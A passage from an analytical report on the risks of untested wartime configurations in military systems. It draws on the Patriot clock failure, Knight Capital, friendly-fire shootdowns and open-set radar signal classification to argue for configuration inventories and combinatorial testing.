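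In an emergency, the centre sends out mission data before doing the compatibility check in step 5. That check covers only the loading and test equipment, and the centre still does the laboratory test before sending out the data. The likely problems are a test set that reports a false fault or a file that won't load on some aircraft. But a force going to war could make many changes under emergency rules, which could leave several units with different editions of the same file.

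The Department of the Air Force does not treat a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft, so the change needs no formal modification proposal. This saves time, which matters because an update that took months to approve would be of little use against a radar that has just changed. But a new signature can alter what a system recognises as a target as much as new code can. For an autonomous weapon, the inventory should therefore list a data change by its possible effect on firing, whether or not it formally counts as a modification.

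Ownership is also divided. The 53d Electronic Warfare Group in Florida writes mission data for combat aircraft, while an office in Georgia maintains most of the operational flight programs, the main software that reads the data. Each wing keeps a list of its operational and training software. The centres produce separate data for training, so a crew may have trained for years with a file that it will not use in war.

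Blanking settings are easy to overlook. A blanking system briefly disables one transmitter or receiver so that another on the same aircraft can work. If a new jamming pattern transmits for longer, the aircraft's own warning receiver may be blanked for longer. The Air Force requires engineers to check for this whenever a change affects what an aircraft transmits, and to test and release any new blanking settings together with the change. The pattern and the blanking settings therefore need separate lines in the inventory, with a note that neither is valid without the other.

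### F-35 mission data

The F-35, a stealth fighter flown by the United States and many allies, depends heavily on mission data files. These files guide where the sensors search for signals and how the aircraft identifies what they find. Specialists prepare different files for different regions, so an aircraft that moves from Europe to the Pacific can need a new file even though nothing on board has changed.

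Preparing these files has been slow. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) described in its annual report for 2016 an urgent reprogramming exercise that took the laboratory twice the hours the Air Force allows for a mature system. In December 2024 the commander of the Air Force's spectrum warfare wing was still looking for tools to reprogram the F-35 and other aircraft faster, according to a headline on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *mission data files* page. Neither source gives the current reprogramming time.

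The program that reads the files also keeps changing. *F-35 Lightning II*, DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 assessment, covers two hardware configurations, each with its own series of software. For the older hardware, developers planned three iterations of the latest software version but needed at least thirteen. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on that version, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken.

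A successful run therefore stops being good evidence when the software changes. If a force has two combinations of hardware and software and six regional files (an invented number), it has twelve pairings to test, and it must repeat six of those tests for each new software version. A laboratory that can't keep up will have to choose which pairings to test, and the inventory should list the ones it left out.

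Developers made the software on the newer hardware more stable by switching off some combat functions that the older aircraft already had. By the end of September 2025, the services had accepted 158 aircraft with this hardware, and DOT&E did not consider any of them capable of combat. If developers switch the functions back on later, years of use on the older aircraft will be only partial evidence that the functions work on the new computers.

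Pilots sometimes have to reset the F-35's mission systems in flight. The maintenance network can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them, so reliability figures leave out many of the failures. An inventory compiled from the same records would count the systems' operating hours without subtracting the interruptions.

### A published limit on Link 16

Link 16 is the radio network on which US and allied aircraft, ships and air-defence units share the positions of objects they are tracking. It uses the same frequencies as civil air navigation. A US rule on one family of Link 16 terminals, *47 C.F.R. § 87.479*, prohibits transmission if a single user fills more than 20 per cent of the available time slots, or if all the users in an area together fill more than 40 per cent. The armed forces' current limits may differ.

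*Joint Tactical Information Distribution System*, an encyclopedia article, puts a full network at 396,288 pulses in each 12-second frame. Under the 40 per cent limit, all users in an area may together send about 158,500. If a commander lifts the limit in war, they can send two and a half times as many pulses, and the receiving computers may have to sort and merge proportionally more messages.

Both numbers are public, but forces rarely run the network at full load because airliners use the same band. Crews know how the network behaves at 40 per cent. Above that, they have to rely on calculation or on laboratory tests, in which terminals can exchange signals through cables.

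The limit also comes with an interlock, a protection feature that can shut off a terminal's transmitter. The rule forbids transmission if the pulses stray more than 5 per cent from their specified width, or if too much energy falls near the two frequencies that air traffic control uses to query aircraft. Crews can override the interlock in combat, and the terminal will then keep transmitting even with a fault that would have silenced it in peacetime. The list should have separate lines for lifting the limit and overriding the interlock, since a commander might want the extra capacity without giving up the shut-off.

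### Code that is present but switched off

Deactivated code is included on purpose but does not run in a given configuration. Civil aviation has detailed rules for it in DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011. The standard distinguishes deactivated code from dead code, which results from a development error and normally has to be removed.

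If no approved configuration uses a piece of deactivated code, developers must show by analysis and testing that it can't start by accident. If an approved configuration does use it, they must set up that configuration and add tests until the code meets the same coverage requirements as the rest of the software. For the most critical software, those tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "fire if the object is hostile and inside the zone", the tests would have to show that changing either condition alone can change the result.

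A wartime mode falls under the stricter requirement because its owner means to switch it on. Even thorough proof that the mode stays off in peacetime meets only part of DO-178C, a civil standard that a weapons programme follows only if its contract or its own authorities require it. Full coverage also shows only that the tests exercised the code as written, so it can't reveal a missing rule, such as one for a signal nobody anticipated.

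The standard lets developers test a data file separately from the program under certain conditions. One condition is that they can verify all the behaviour the file's contents can produce. This is feasible for a table of engine limits but much harder for a threat library with thousands of entries, each of which may match a signal differently when several emitters transmit at once.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after dormant code began trading. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

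Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A function called Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop, and did not retest it.

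In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no value attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On 1 August, orders with the flag set to "yes" reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

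Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not set these up as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

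Comparing settings would not have found this fault, because the flag had the correct value on every server while the code that read it differed. An inventory therefore has to cover each machine as well as each setting, and list every piece of code that responds to a reused flag or message. When Knight tried to return to the old configuration, it activated the function it was trying to stop, so the inventory also has to include what remains after someone removes the new code.

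Power Peg failed because of work on the program around it, and the loss came seven years after the change to the counter. A reserve mode that passed all its tests in 2020 may have broken in the same way since then, and its owner would have no reason to check.

### Running time at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

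The Army had developed Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. It expected crews to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and guarded fixed sites against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds to predict where a target would appear next. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits to store the result. Each tick therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds.

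To follow a target, the radar searched only the range gate, a small region around the target's predicted position. As the clock error grew, the gate moved away from the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Project officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. At that rate, the shift at Dhahran was about 250 per cent. With a correct clock, the battery could have tracked the Scud and fired at it, but might still have missed.

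On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but officials did not work this out because they assumed that US crews were not running their batteries for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

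Restarting the Patriot battery would have reset its clock in 60 to 90 seconds. If an inventory had listed running time, along with the longest tested value and the person responsible for it, someone might have ordered a restart every few hours. But there was little evidence to base that entry on, because Patriot had no built-in data recorder and US commanders did not attach external ones for fear that they would shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and their data revealed the fault.

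The clock routine behind the Dhahran failure ran every time a crew switched on a Patriot, so it was among the most frequently used parts of the system, not hidden or dormant code. The combination of a long run and a fast target was new. GAO found that the shift grew in proportion to both, so a Patriot tracking an aircraft at 1,500 miles an hour would have had to run for about 50 hours to reach the shift that it reached in 20 hours with a Scud.

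### How many combinations to test

If the inventory has twenty items and each has only a peacetime and a wartime value, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years. A force intends to use only two of them, one with every item at its peacetime value and one with every item at its wartime value. It may end up in one of the others if a file fails to load, a technician misses a machine or a commander leaves one permission unchanged.

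A combination of only a few particular values is enough to trigger most faults. The twenty items form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of peacetime and wartime values, which makes 760 combinations. Eight tests can cover them all. The first test uses the full war configuration. In the other seven, each item returns to its peacetime value in exactly four tests, and no two items use the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for twenty items.

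The tests cover every combination of wartime and peacetime values for any two items. Both items have their wartime values in the first test. Each has its peacetime value in four of the other seven tests, and since four and four add up to more than seven, both must have their peacetime values together at least once. The two sets of four differ, so each item also has its peacetime value in some test where the other has its wartime value.

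The eight tests can still miss faults that depend on the values of three items. Suppose item A has its peacetime value in tests 2 to 5, item B in tests 4 to 7, and item C in tests 2, 3, 6 and 7. Whenever C has its peacetime value, so does A or B, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only when A and B switch to their wartime values and C does not. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 16 tests. The tests with any one item at its wartime value must cover all pairs of values for the other nineteen, which takes at least eight tests, and the same is true of the tests with that item at its peacetime value.

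In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo examined failure reports from several kinds of software and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure.

| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| NASA distributed database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
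| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |

If a war configuration resembled these systems, tests of every pair could trigger between 70 and 97 per cent of its faults. That range is wide, and none of the systems was a weapon. The browser and server had many users, who may already have found the simple faults and left the complicated ones. If so, code that hardly anyone has run should contain more simple faults, and a small set of tests should find a larger share of its faults. This is a guess, but a force could test it by counting the conditions behind each fault that its own laboratory finds.

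A larger set of tests may be more useful for a reserve mode. Engineers can run the full war configuration once and then twenty more times, each time leaving a different item at its peacetime value. These 21 tests cover the most likely mishap, a single item that fails to switch, and would catch the fault in A, B and C that the eight tests missed. Testing every pair of unswitched items would add 190 tests, which is feasible in a simulator but probably not with real equipment.

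No set of tests can cover an item missing from the inventory. For example, if running time had been left out and each test had lasted an hour, tests of every pair of Patriot's software settings would have passed. Including running time makes testing slow, because each item has its wartime value in four of the eight tests. If that value is 100 hours, those four tests alone take almost 17 days on one set of equipment.

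## What happens when linked systems change configuration together

A battery can pass all its own tests and still fail when the rest of the force changes configuration with it. Fighters, ships and neighbouring batteries load their wartime files at about the same time, and each relies on signals or data from the others. No public record describes a whole force switching to reserve modes together. The closest evidence comes from friendly-fire accidents in combat, though no secret reserve mode is publicly known to have caused any of the accidents described below.

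### How errors start and spread

Many systems can fail at once if they all load the same faulty data. Suppose a reprogramming centre sends thirty batteries a threat library that lacks the radar pattern friendly fighters will transmit only in war. This omission is more likely because the fighters' owners have reason to hide the pattern even from the people who write libraries for other weapons. When war starts, all thirty batteries list the fighters as unknown. A commander who asks a second battery to check the first gets the same wrong answer and may take it as confirmation.

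Wrong data has misled linked warning systems before. According to *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on how software contributes to military accidents, training data helped set off a false alert in US missile-warning computers in 1979. The United States began preparing to retaliate for a Soviet attack that was not happening.

Two modes can also work properly alone but be dangerous together. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a battery sends a radio query and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. In war, an air force might keep its transponders silent so that the enemy cannot track the replies, while an army might set its batteries to treat any fast object that does not reply as hostile. Each setting is reasonable alone, but together they would cause the batteries to treat fast friendly aircraft as hostile. Neither service would find this fault by testing only its own equipment.

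Radars can also physically interfere with each other. When two Patriot air-defence radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", the paths of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Engineers testing one radar alone would not have seen these tracks.

Crews may have to work with unfamiliar displays and alarms when they most need to understand them. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system, which tracks targets and directs weapons, had accurate data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* reports that the display had no indicator for the rate of climb, so operators had to calculate it from readings taken at different times.

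The link between ships may have added to the confusion. In one reconstruction, Aegis replaced the airliner's track number with one from another US ship and gave the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's data. No reserve mode is publicly known to have been involved, but a crew used to peacetime track numbers and screens showing few aircraft could make a similar mistake on the first day of a war.

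Automatic responses can spread an error before anyone has time to stop it. Suppose a battery labels an airliner as a missile and shares the label over a network that updates every 12 seconds. A second battery prepares to fire. A jammer starts up against the supposed missile's data link, and some of the noise blocks the airliner's IFF reply, which was the best evidence that the label was wrong. If an operator needs 30 seconds to become suspicious, the network has updated at least twice by then. The same network could carry a correction just as quickly, but only if its designers had provided a command for withdrawing a label.

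### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

US Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explained that the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they guarded. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

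The first friendly aircraft that Patriot crews hit was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

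The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. That seems right for Iraq, which the coalition had watched for years. But if an enemy had reserve modes of its own, a missile that behaved in a new way might not meet tight criteria, so a force that tightened them to protect its aircraft would have to accept more risk to its radars.

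The battery was also incomplete. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked full information about nearby aircraft. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could still send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission.

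The Ministry of Defence concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and it listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But two checks listed separately in an inventory can depend on the same power supply, and if the power failure disabled both modes, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft.

Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army trained its crews to react quickly and trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design but judged it a poor match for this war, which had nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had classified 99.9 per cent of those flights correctly and labelled the rest as missiles, it would still have mislabelled 41 friendly aircraft, and about four in five missile labels would have been wrong. A crew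 expecting a missile raid would have had little reason to suspect that the labels were so unreliable. If the crew at the Tornado's battery had waited, the computer would probably have changed its label as the aircraft's path changed.

Two more incidents followed. A Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy site and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy in his F/A-18C (The Register, 2004). The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, and *Machine Failing* connects this case with the ghost tracks.

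No secret reserve mode is publicly known to have caused any of the three incidents. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its classified report and said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It did find that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Moving to wartime operation can therefore expose known weaknesses. It can also leave a unit in a configuration that nobody planned, as when the battery that shot down the Tornado had permission to fire before it had the equipment to see who was flying.

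### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first fighter ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second fighter. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the carrier's group. They also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Air Force Times' account of the Navy's 152-page investigation.

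Much of the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft worked badly. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks and failed for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, describes several kinds of intermittent IFF failure. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

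The IFF trouble was partly a software problem, and it affected other ships too. A Navy officer told reporters that investigators had found an IFF interoperability fault "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Officials did not say how much the fleet-wide fault contributed to this shootdown. But if every ship had it, a second cruiser asked to confirm the target might have made the same mistake.

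The training findings show that the ships had spent little time working together. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was responsible for the carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. An official in the group complained that a joint exercise had been too short for crews to try something else when a procedure did not work. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also mentions a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (roughly, speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake) aboard the *Gettysburg*.

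Investigators held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire. They called it "neither responsible nor prudent" but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. His ship had not helped plan that day's strike on Yemen, and he was surprised when jets from the strike were reassigned to air defence. His crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Since the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, a prompt order could at most have stopped the second shot.

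No secret reserve mode is publicly known to have played a part, although the Navy redacted sections of the published report. The accident came three days after the *Gettysburg* rejoined the group and hours after the group's first strike. The Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. The admiral who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Crews had learned to work with each fault separately, but the faults became far more dangerous when they occurred together in combat.

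An autonomous weapon could test its own identification equipment and hold fire if the test failed. This might have helped aboard the *Gettysburg*, where people assumed that Link 16 and IFF were working. It would also give an enemy who could disrupt IFF a way to stop the weapon from firing. A launcher that takes orders only over a data link would not receive a pilot's spoken warning over the radio unless its designers had given it a way to do so.

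### Kuwait, March 2026

Friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members survived. In September, Valduga reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that figures from the US Congressional Research Service also listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire.

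CENTCOM did not give a cause or identify the weapon in its statement. Unnamed sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter, a possibility CENTCOM declined to discuss. If a pilot made a mistake, the incident would reveal little about automated ground batteries. No secret reserve mode is publicly known to have been involved. But the incident does show that allied forces can shoot each other down in the first days of a war, when many of them are in action together for the first time.

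### Twenty systems and 190 pairs

A joint change is more likely to fail than any of the individual changes in it. If twenty systems each switch to their war configuration correctly 99 per cent of the time, and their faults are independent, the chance that all twenty switch correctly is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent. At least one system would therefore fail to switch correctly in roughly one of every five or six attempts.

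Systems that all switch correctly may still interfere with one another. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, and if each pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful interaction, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>190</sup>, or about 17 per cent. The chance that every system switches correctly and no pair interferes is then about 68 per cent. With six systems, which form 15 pairs, the chance of a harmful interaction falls to 1.5 per cent. To keep it to 1 per cent with twenty systems, the force would need to reduce the risk for each pair to about one in 19,000.

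These percentages are invented, and they apply only if the systems fail independently. Systems that share data do not, because if all twenty load the same faulty file, they fail together. In the table, each system's chance of failure stays at 1 per cent and only the source of the failures changes.

| Source of each system's failures | All twenty switch correctly | One or two fail | Three or more fail |
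|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 82% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Half separate faults, half a shared file | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| One shared file | 99% | 0% | 1% (all twenty) |

Shared data makes a trouble-free change more likely, but it also makes a widespread failure much more likely. An average of 0.2 systems fail per attempt in every row, so counting failures in a few rehearsals would not show which row applies. A force that rehearsed the change fifty times with one shared file would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failures, and might conclude that its systems were very reliable.

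Sharing also weakens the protection that one system gives another. If two radars misidentify an aircraft 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same aircraft once in 10,000 cases. If all their errors come from a shared threat library, both are wrong once in 100. Giving the radars separately written libraries would restore some of the protection, but it would double the work of reprogramming, and the two libraries might classify the same friendly aircraft differently.

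Interactions are not independent either, because a transmitter that moves to a new frequency might disturb all nineteen other systems at once. If one system has a 1 per cent chance of doing that, and no other pair interferes, the average number of disturbed pairs is still 0.19. The chance of any interference falls from 17 per cent to 1 per cent, but any interference that does occur affects the whole force.

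### The dispute over causes

Researchers disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable. Under Perrow's theory of normal accidents, they are inevitable, partly because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of command. Tight coupling requires central authority, since a small fault can become a disaster before local staff have conferred, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the equipment, who understand how it is behaving. The *Gettysburg* needed both at once, because someone had to halt firing across the whole ship within seconds, but the people who best understood the situation were in the aircraft.

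According to high-reliability theory, which grew partly out of the carrier studies by La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts, organisations stay safe by practising constantly, deferring to experienced operators, studying their failures and letting authority move between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. The Navy's findings on the *Gettysburg* fit this theory well, because investigators blamed a shortage of joint practice and a crew that did not correct its captain.

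*Machine Failing* puts more weight on decisions made years before an accident, when officials and contractors design the software. US military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements, write the program and test it in sequence. Operators see the result late, when changes are expensive. As a result, awkward displays reach service, developers miss conditions that a user would have mentioned, and known faults stay unrepaired. In this account, the Patriot's problems in 2003 go back at least to a 1985 software modernisation contract. The clock error at Dhahran also fits, because specialists had misjudged how crews would use the system.

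The article concedes that the F/A-18C case fits Perrow's theory best, because the ghost tracks came from an interaction that developers would have struggled to foresee, whereas most of Patriot's IFF problems were well known to crews and pilots. This distinction seems fair, though how hard an interaction is to foresee depends on how people test. Testing two radars side by side on a range might have revealed the ghost tracks even if no designer had predicted them.

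None of these theories was developed for reserve modes, but each suggests a different expectation about behaviour that hardly anyone has run.

| Theory | What it suggests about an unexercised mode | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Unforeseen interactions will appear when many systems switch, even after careful preparation | A long record of large joint changes without serious accidents |
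| High reliability | Risk falls as the same crews practise the mode together | Practised crews having as many accidents as new ones |
| *Machine Failing* | The worst faults date from design, and operators would have found many of them if developers had let them try the mode early | Accidents coming mostly from faults that early users could not have noticed |

Secrecy makes the last two expectations bleaker, because a force that tells only a few people about a mode has fewer crews to practise it and fewer operators to tell the programmers what is wrong. *Machine Failing* also cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile-defence systems need vastly different software settings for field tests and for real use, so even operators who join the tests may be practising with settings they will not use in war.

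The available evidence cannot settle the dispute. *Machine Failing* compares three accidents with one success, planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. That software was developed more iteratively, but it did not involve a weapon. Since waterfall development was common across US programmes, it cannot by itself explain why one system had an accident and another did not. Perrow's claim is difficult to refute because his supporters can attribute a long safe period to luck. A weakness of high-reliability research is that many of its military examples come from outside combat, where safety had fewer competing priorities.

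The choice of theory affects how a force would spend its last month before a joint change. A force that followed Perrow would favour cutting links between systems, or switching them in stages so that fewer pairs interact for the first time at once. One persuaded by high-reliability research would spend the month on joint drills. *Machine Failing* would have more operators work with the programmers, though by then it might be too late to change the design.

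## Learned behaviour and signals never seen in training

In 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile. Programmers had written the criteria it used, so investigators could read them afterwards and judge them too broad. In machine learning, a computer instead adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. Nobody can read the numbers in the resulting model as a list of rules.

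A force may withhold its wartime model, or the secret signals in its training data, so the model has little record of use when a crisis comes. The enemy's reserve modes are missing from the training data because nobody has intercepted them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCJC*, used simulated and experimental data to develop a method of recognising enemy jamming when new types may appear only in wartime.

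### From pulses to a label

Radar-emitter recognition turns received pulses into the name of a radar. A typical system works in five steps.

1. The receiver detects each pulse and writes a pulse description word. According to *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition*, this records the pulse's arrival time, frequency, width, strength and direction.
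2. Pulses from several radars arrive mixed together, so software sorts them into separate trains, one for each radar. This is called de-interleaving.
3. The software calculates further features. For example, it subtracts successive arrival times to find the interval between pulses.
4. A classifier gives each known type of radar a score for how well it fits the train.
5. The system takes the type with the highest score and passes that label to a pilot's display, a jammer or the engagement logic.

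Sorting pulses by radar is hard because so many radars transmit at once. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026) used a public set of synthetic signals in which each stretch of 256 pulses came from about nine radars on average. Researchers rely on synthetic signals because governments classify real intercepts.

A new mode can cause an error before the signal reaches the classifier. *BladeSEI* (2026), a radar signal dataset paper, explains that some radars change their parameters from one pulse to the next. This can defeat sorting methods based on hand-picked features and make one radar look like several. If a radar alternates between two frequencies, the software may report two false radars, each with twice the true pulse interval, and pass both to the classifier.

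Some systems do not use pulse description words. In *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning*, Scholl (2025) gave a neural network a picture of the whole received signal. The network identified 50 radars with 97 per cent accuracy, but that figure covers only radars that were in the training data.

### Why a fixed list produces wrong names

*AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines modulation recognition, a closely related task, as choosing a signal's most likely modulation type from a predefined set. A classifier that works this way is called closed-set. If the true type is not in the set, its answer is always wrong. *The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* warns that such models may assign an unknown signal to the most similar known category.

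The usual final calculation, softmax, hides the problem. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 100 per cent. If radars A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the results are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same percentages, although the signal now fits all three radars badly. This is because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and it has no output for a signal that matches none of the radars.

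Open-set recognition lets a network reject a signal. The simplest method rejects any signal whose highest percentage falls below a threshold, such as 90 per cent. This works if the network is unsure about new signals, but a new signal can also resemble a known one closely enough to pass. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) describes a more robust method, OpenMax, which uses the whole set of scores from before the softmax step, because those scores differ in the two cases above.

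Another method measures distance. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), a network converts each drone's radio signal into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Signals from one known type form a cloud of points. The software finds the cloud whose centre is nearest to a new signal, allowing for how widely that cloud spreads in each direction, and rejects the signal if the distance exceeds

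threshold = average distance within the cloud + 3 × standard deviation of those distances.

If signals of one type lie 2 units from their centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. A new signal 4.1 units away counts as unknown and goes into a pool, where software later looks for groups that might be new types.

If the distances follow a normal distribution, this threshold wrongly rejects about one known signal in 740. But engineers cannot calculate what share of unseen signals it will catch, because that depends on where those signals fall. They can measure that share only with signals they have, and these do not include the enemy's reserve modes.

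### Error rates in recent experiments

Rejecting unknown signals usually makes a classifier somewhat less accurate on known ones. *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (2025), a survey, reports an earlier experiment by Shebert and colleagues in which a closed-set classifier correctly identified 94.5 per cent of known signals but could not detect unknown ones. An open-set version detected 95.5 per cent of unknown signals, but its accuracy on known signals fell to 86 per cent. Both results are for signals stronger than the background noise.

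In *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint Enforced Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell three radars apart by small differences in their hardware. Their description of capturing and storing pulses suggests that the signals were recorded, not simulated. They trained a model on two of the radars and kept the third for testing. On average, the model rejected 87.6 per cent of the third radar's signals as unknown and correctly named 91.8 per cent of the signals from the other two. A simple softmax threshold rejected only 66.8 per cent of the third radar's signals.

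In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a model on all three radars at one frequency and tested it at others. The last column of the table shows the results.

| Frequency (MHz) | Unseen radar rejected, softmax threshold | Unseen radar rejected, new method | Radars named correctly after training only at 15,920 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,800 | 70.3% | 95.4% | 65.1% |
| 15,920 | 62.8% | 84.9% | 98.6% |
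| 16,220 | 57.2% | 76.9% | 90.4% |
| 16,340 | 76.8% | 93.4% | 68.2% |

The rejection rate varied widely around its average. At 16,220 megahertz, the new method failed to reject almost a quarter of the unseen radar's signals. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the unseen radar's pulses lasted 8.7 microseconds, while those of both known radars lasted 9.8. An enemy who designed a reserve mode to resemble a known radar would avoid such a difference.

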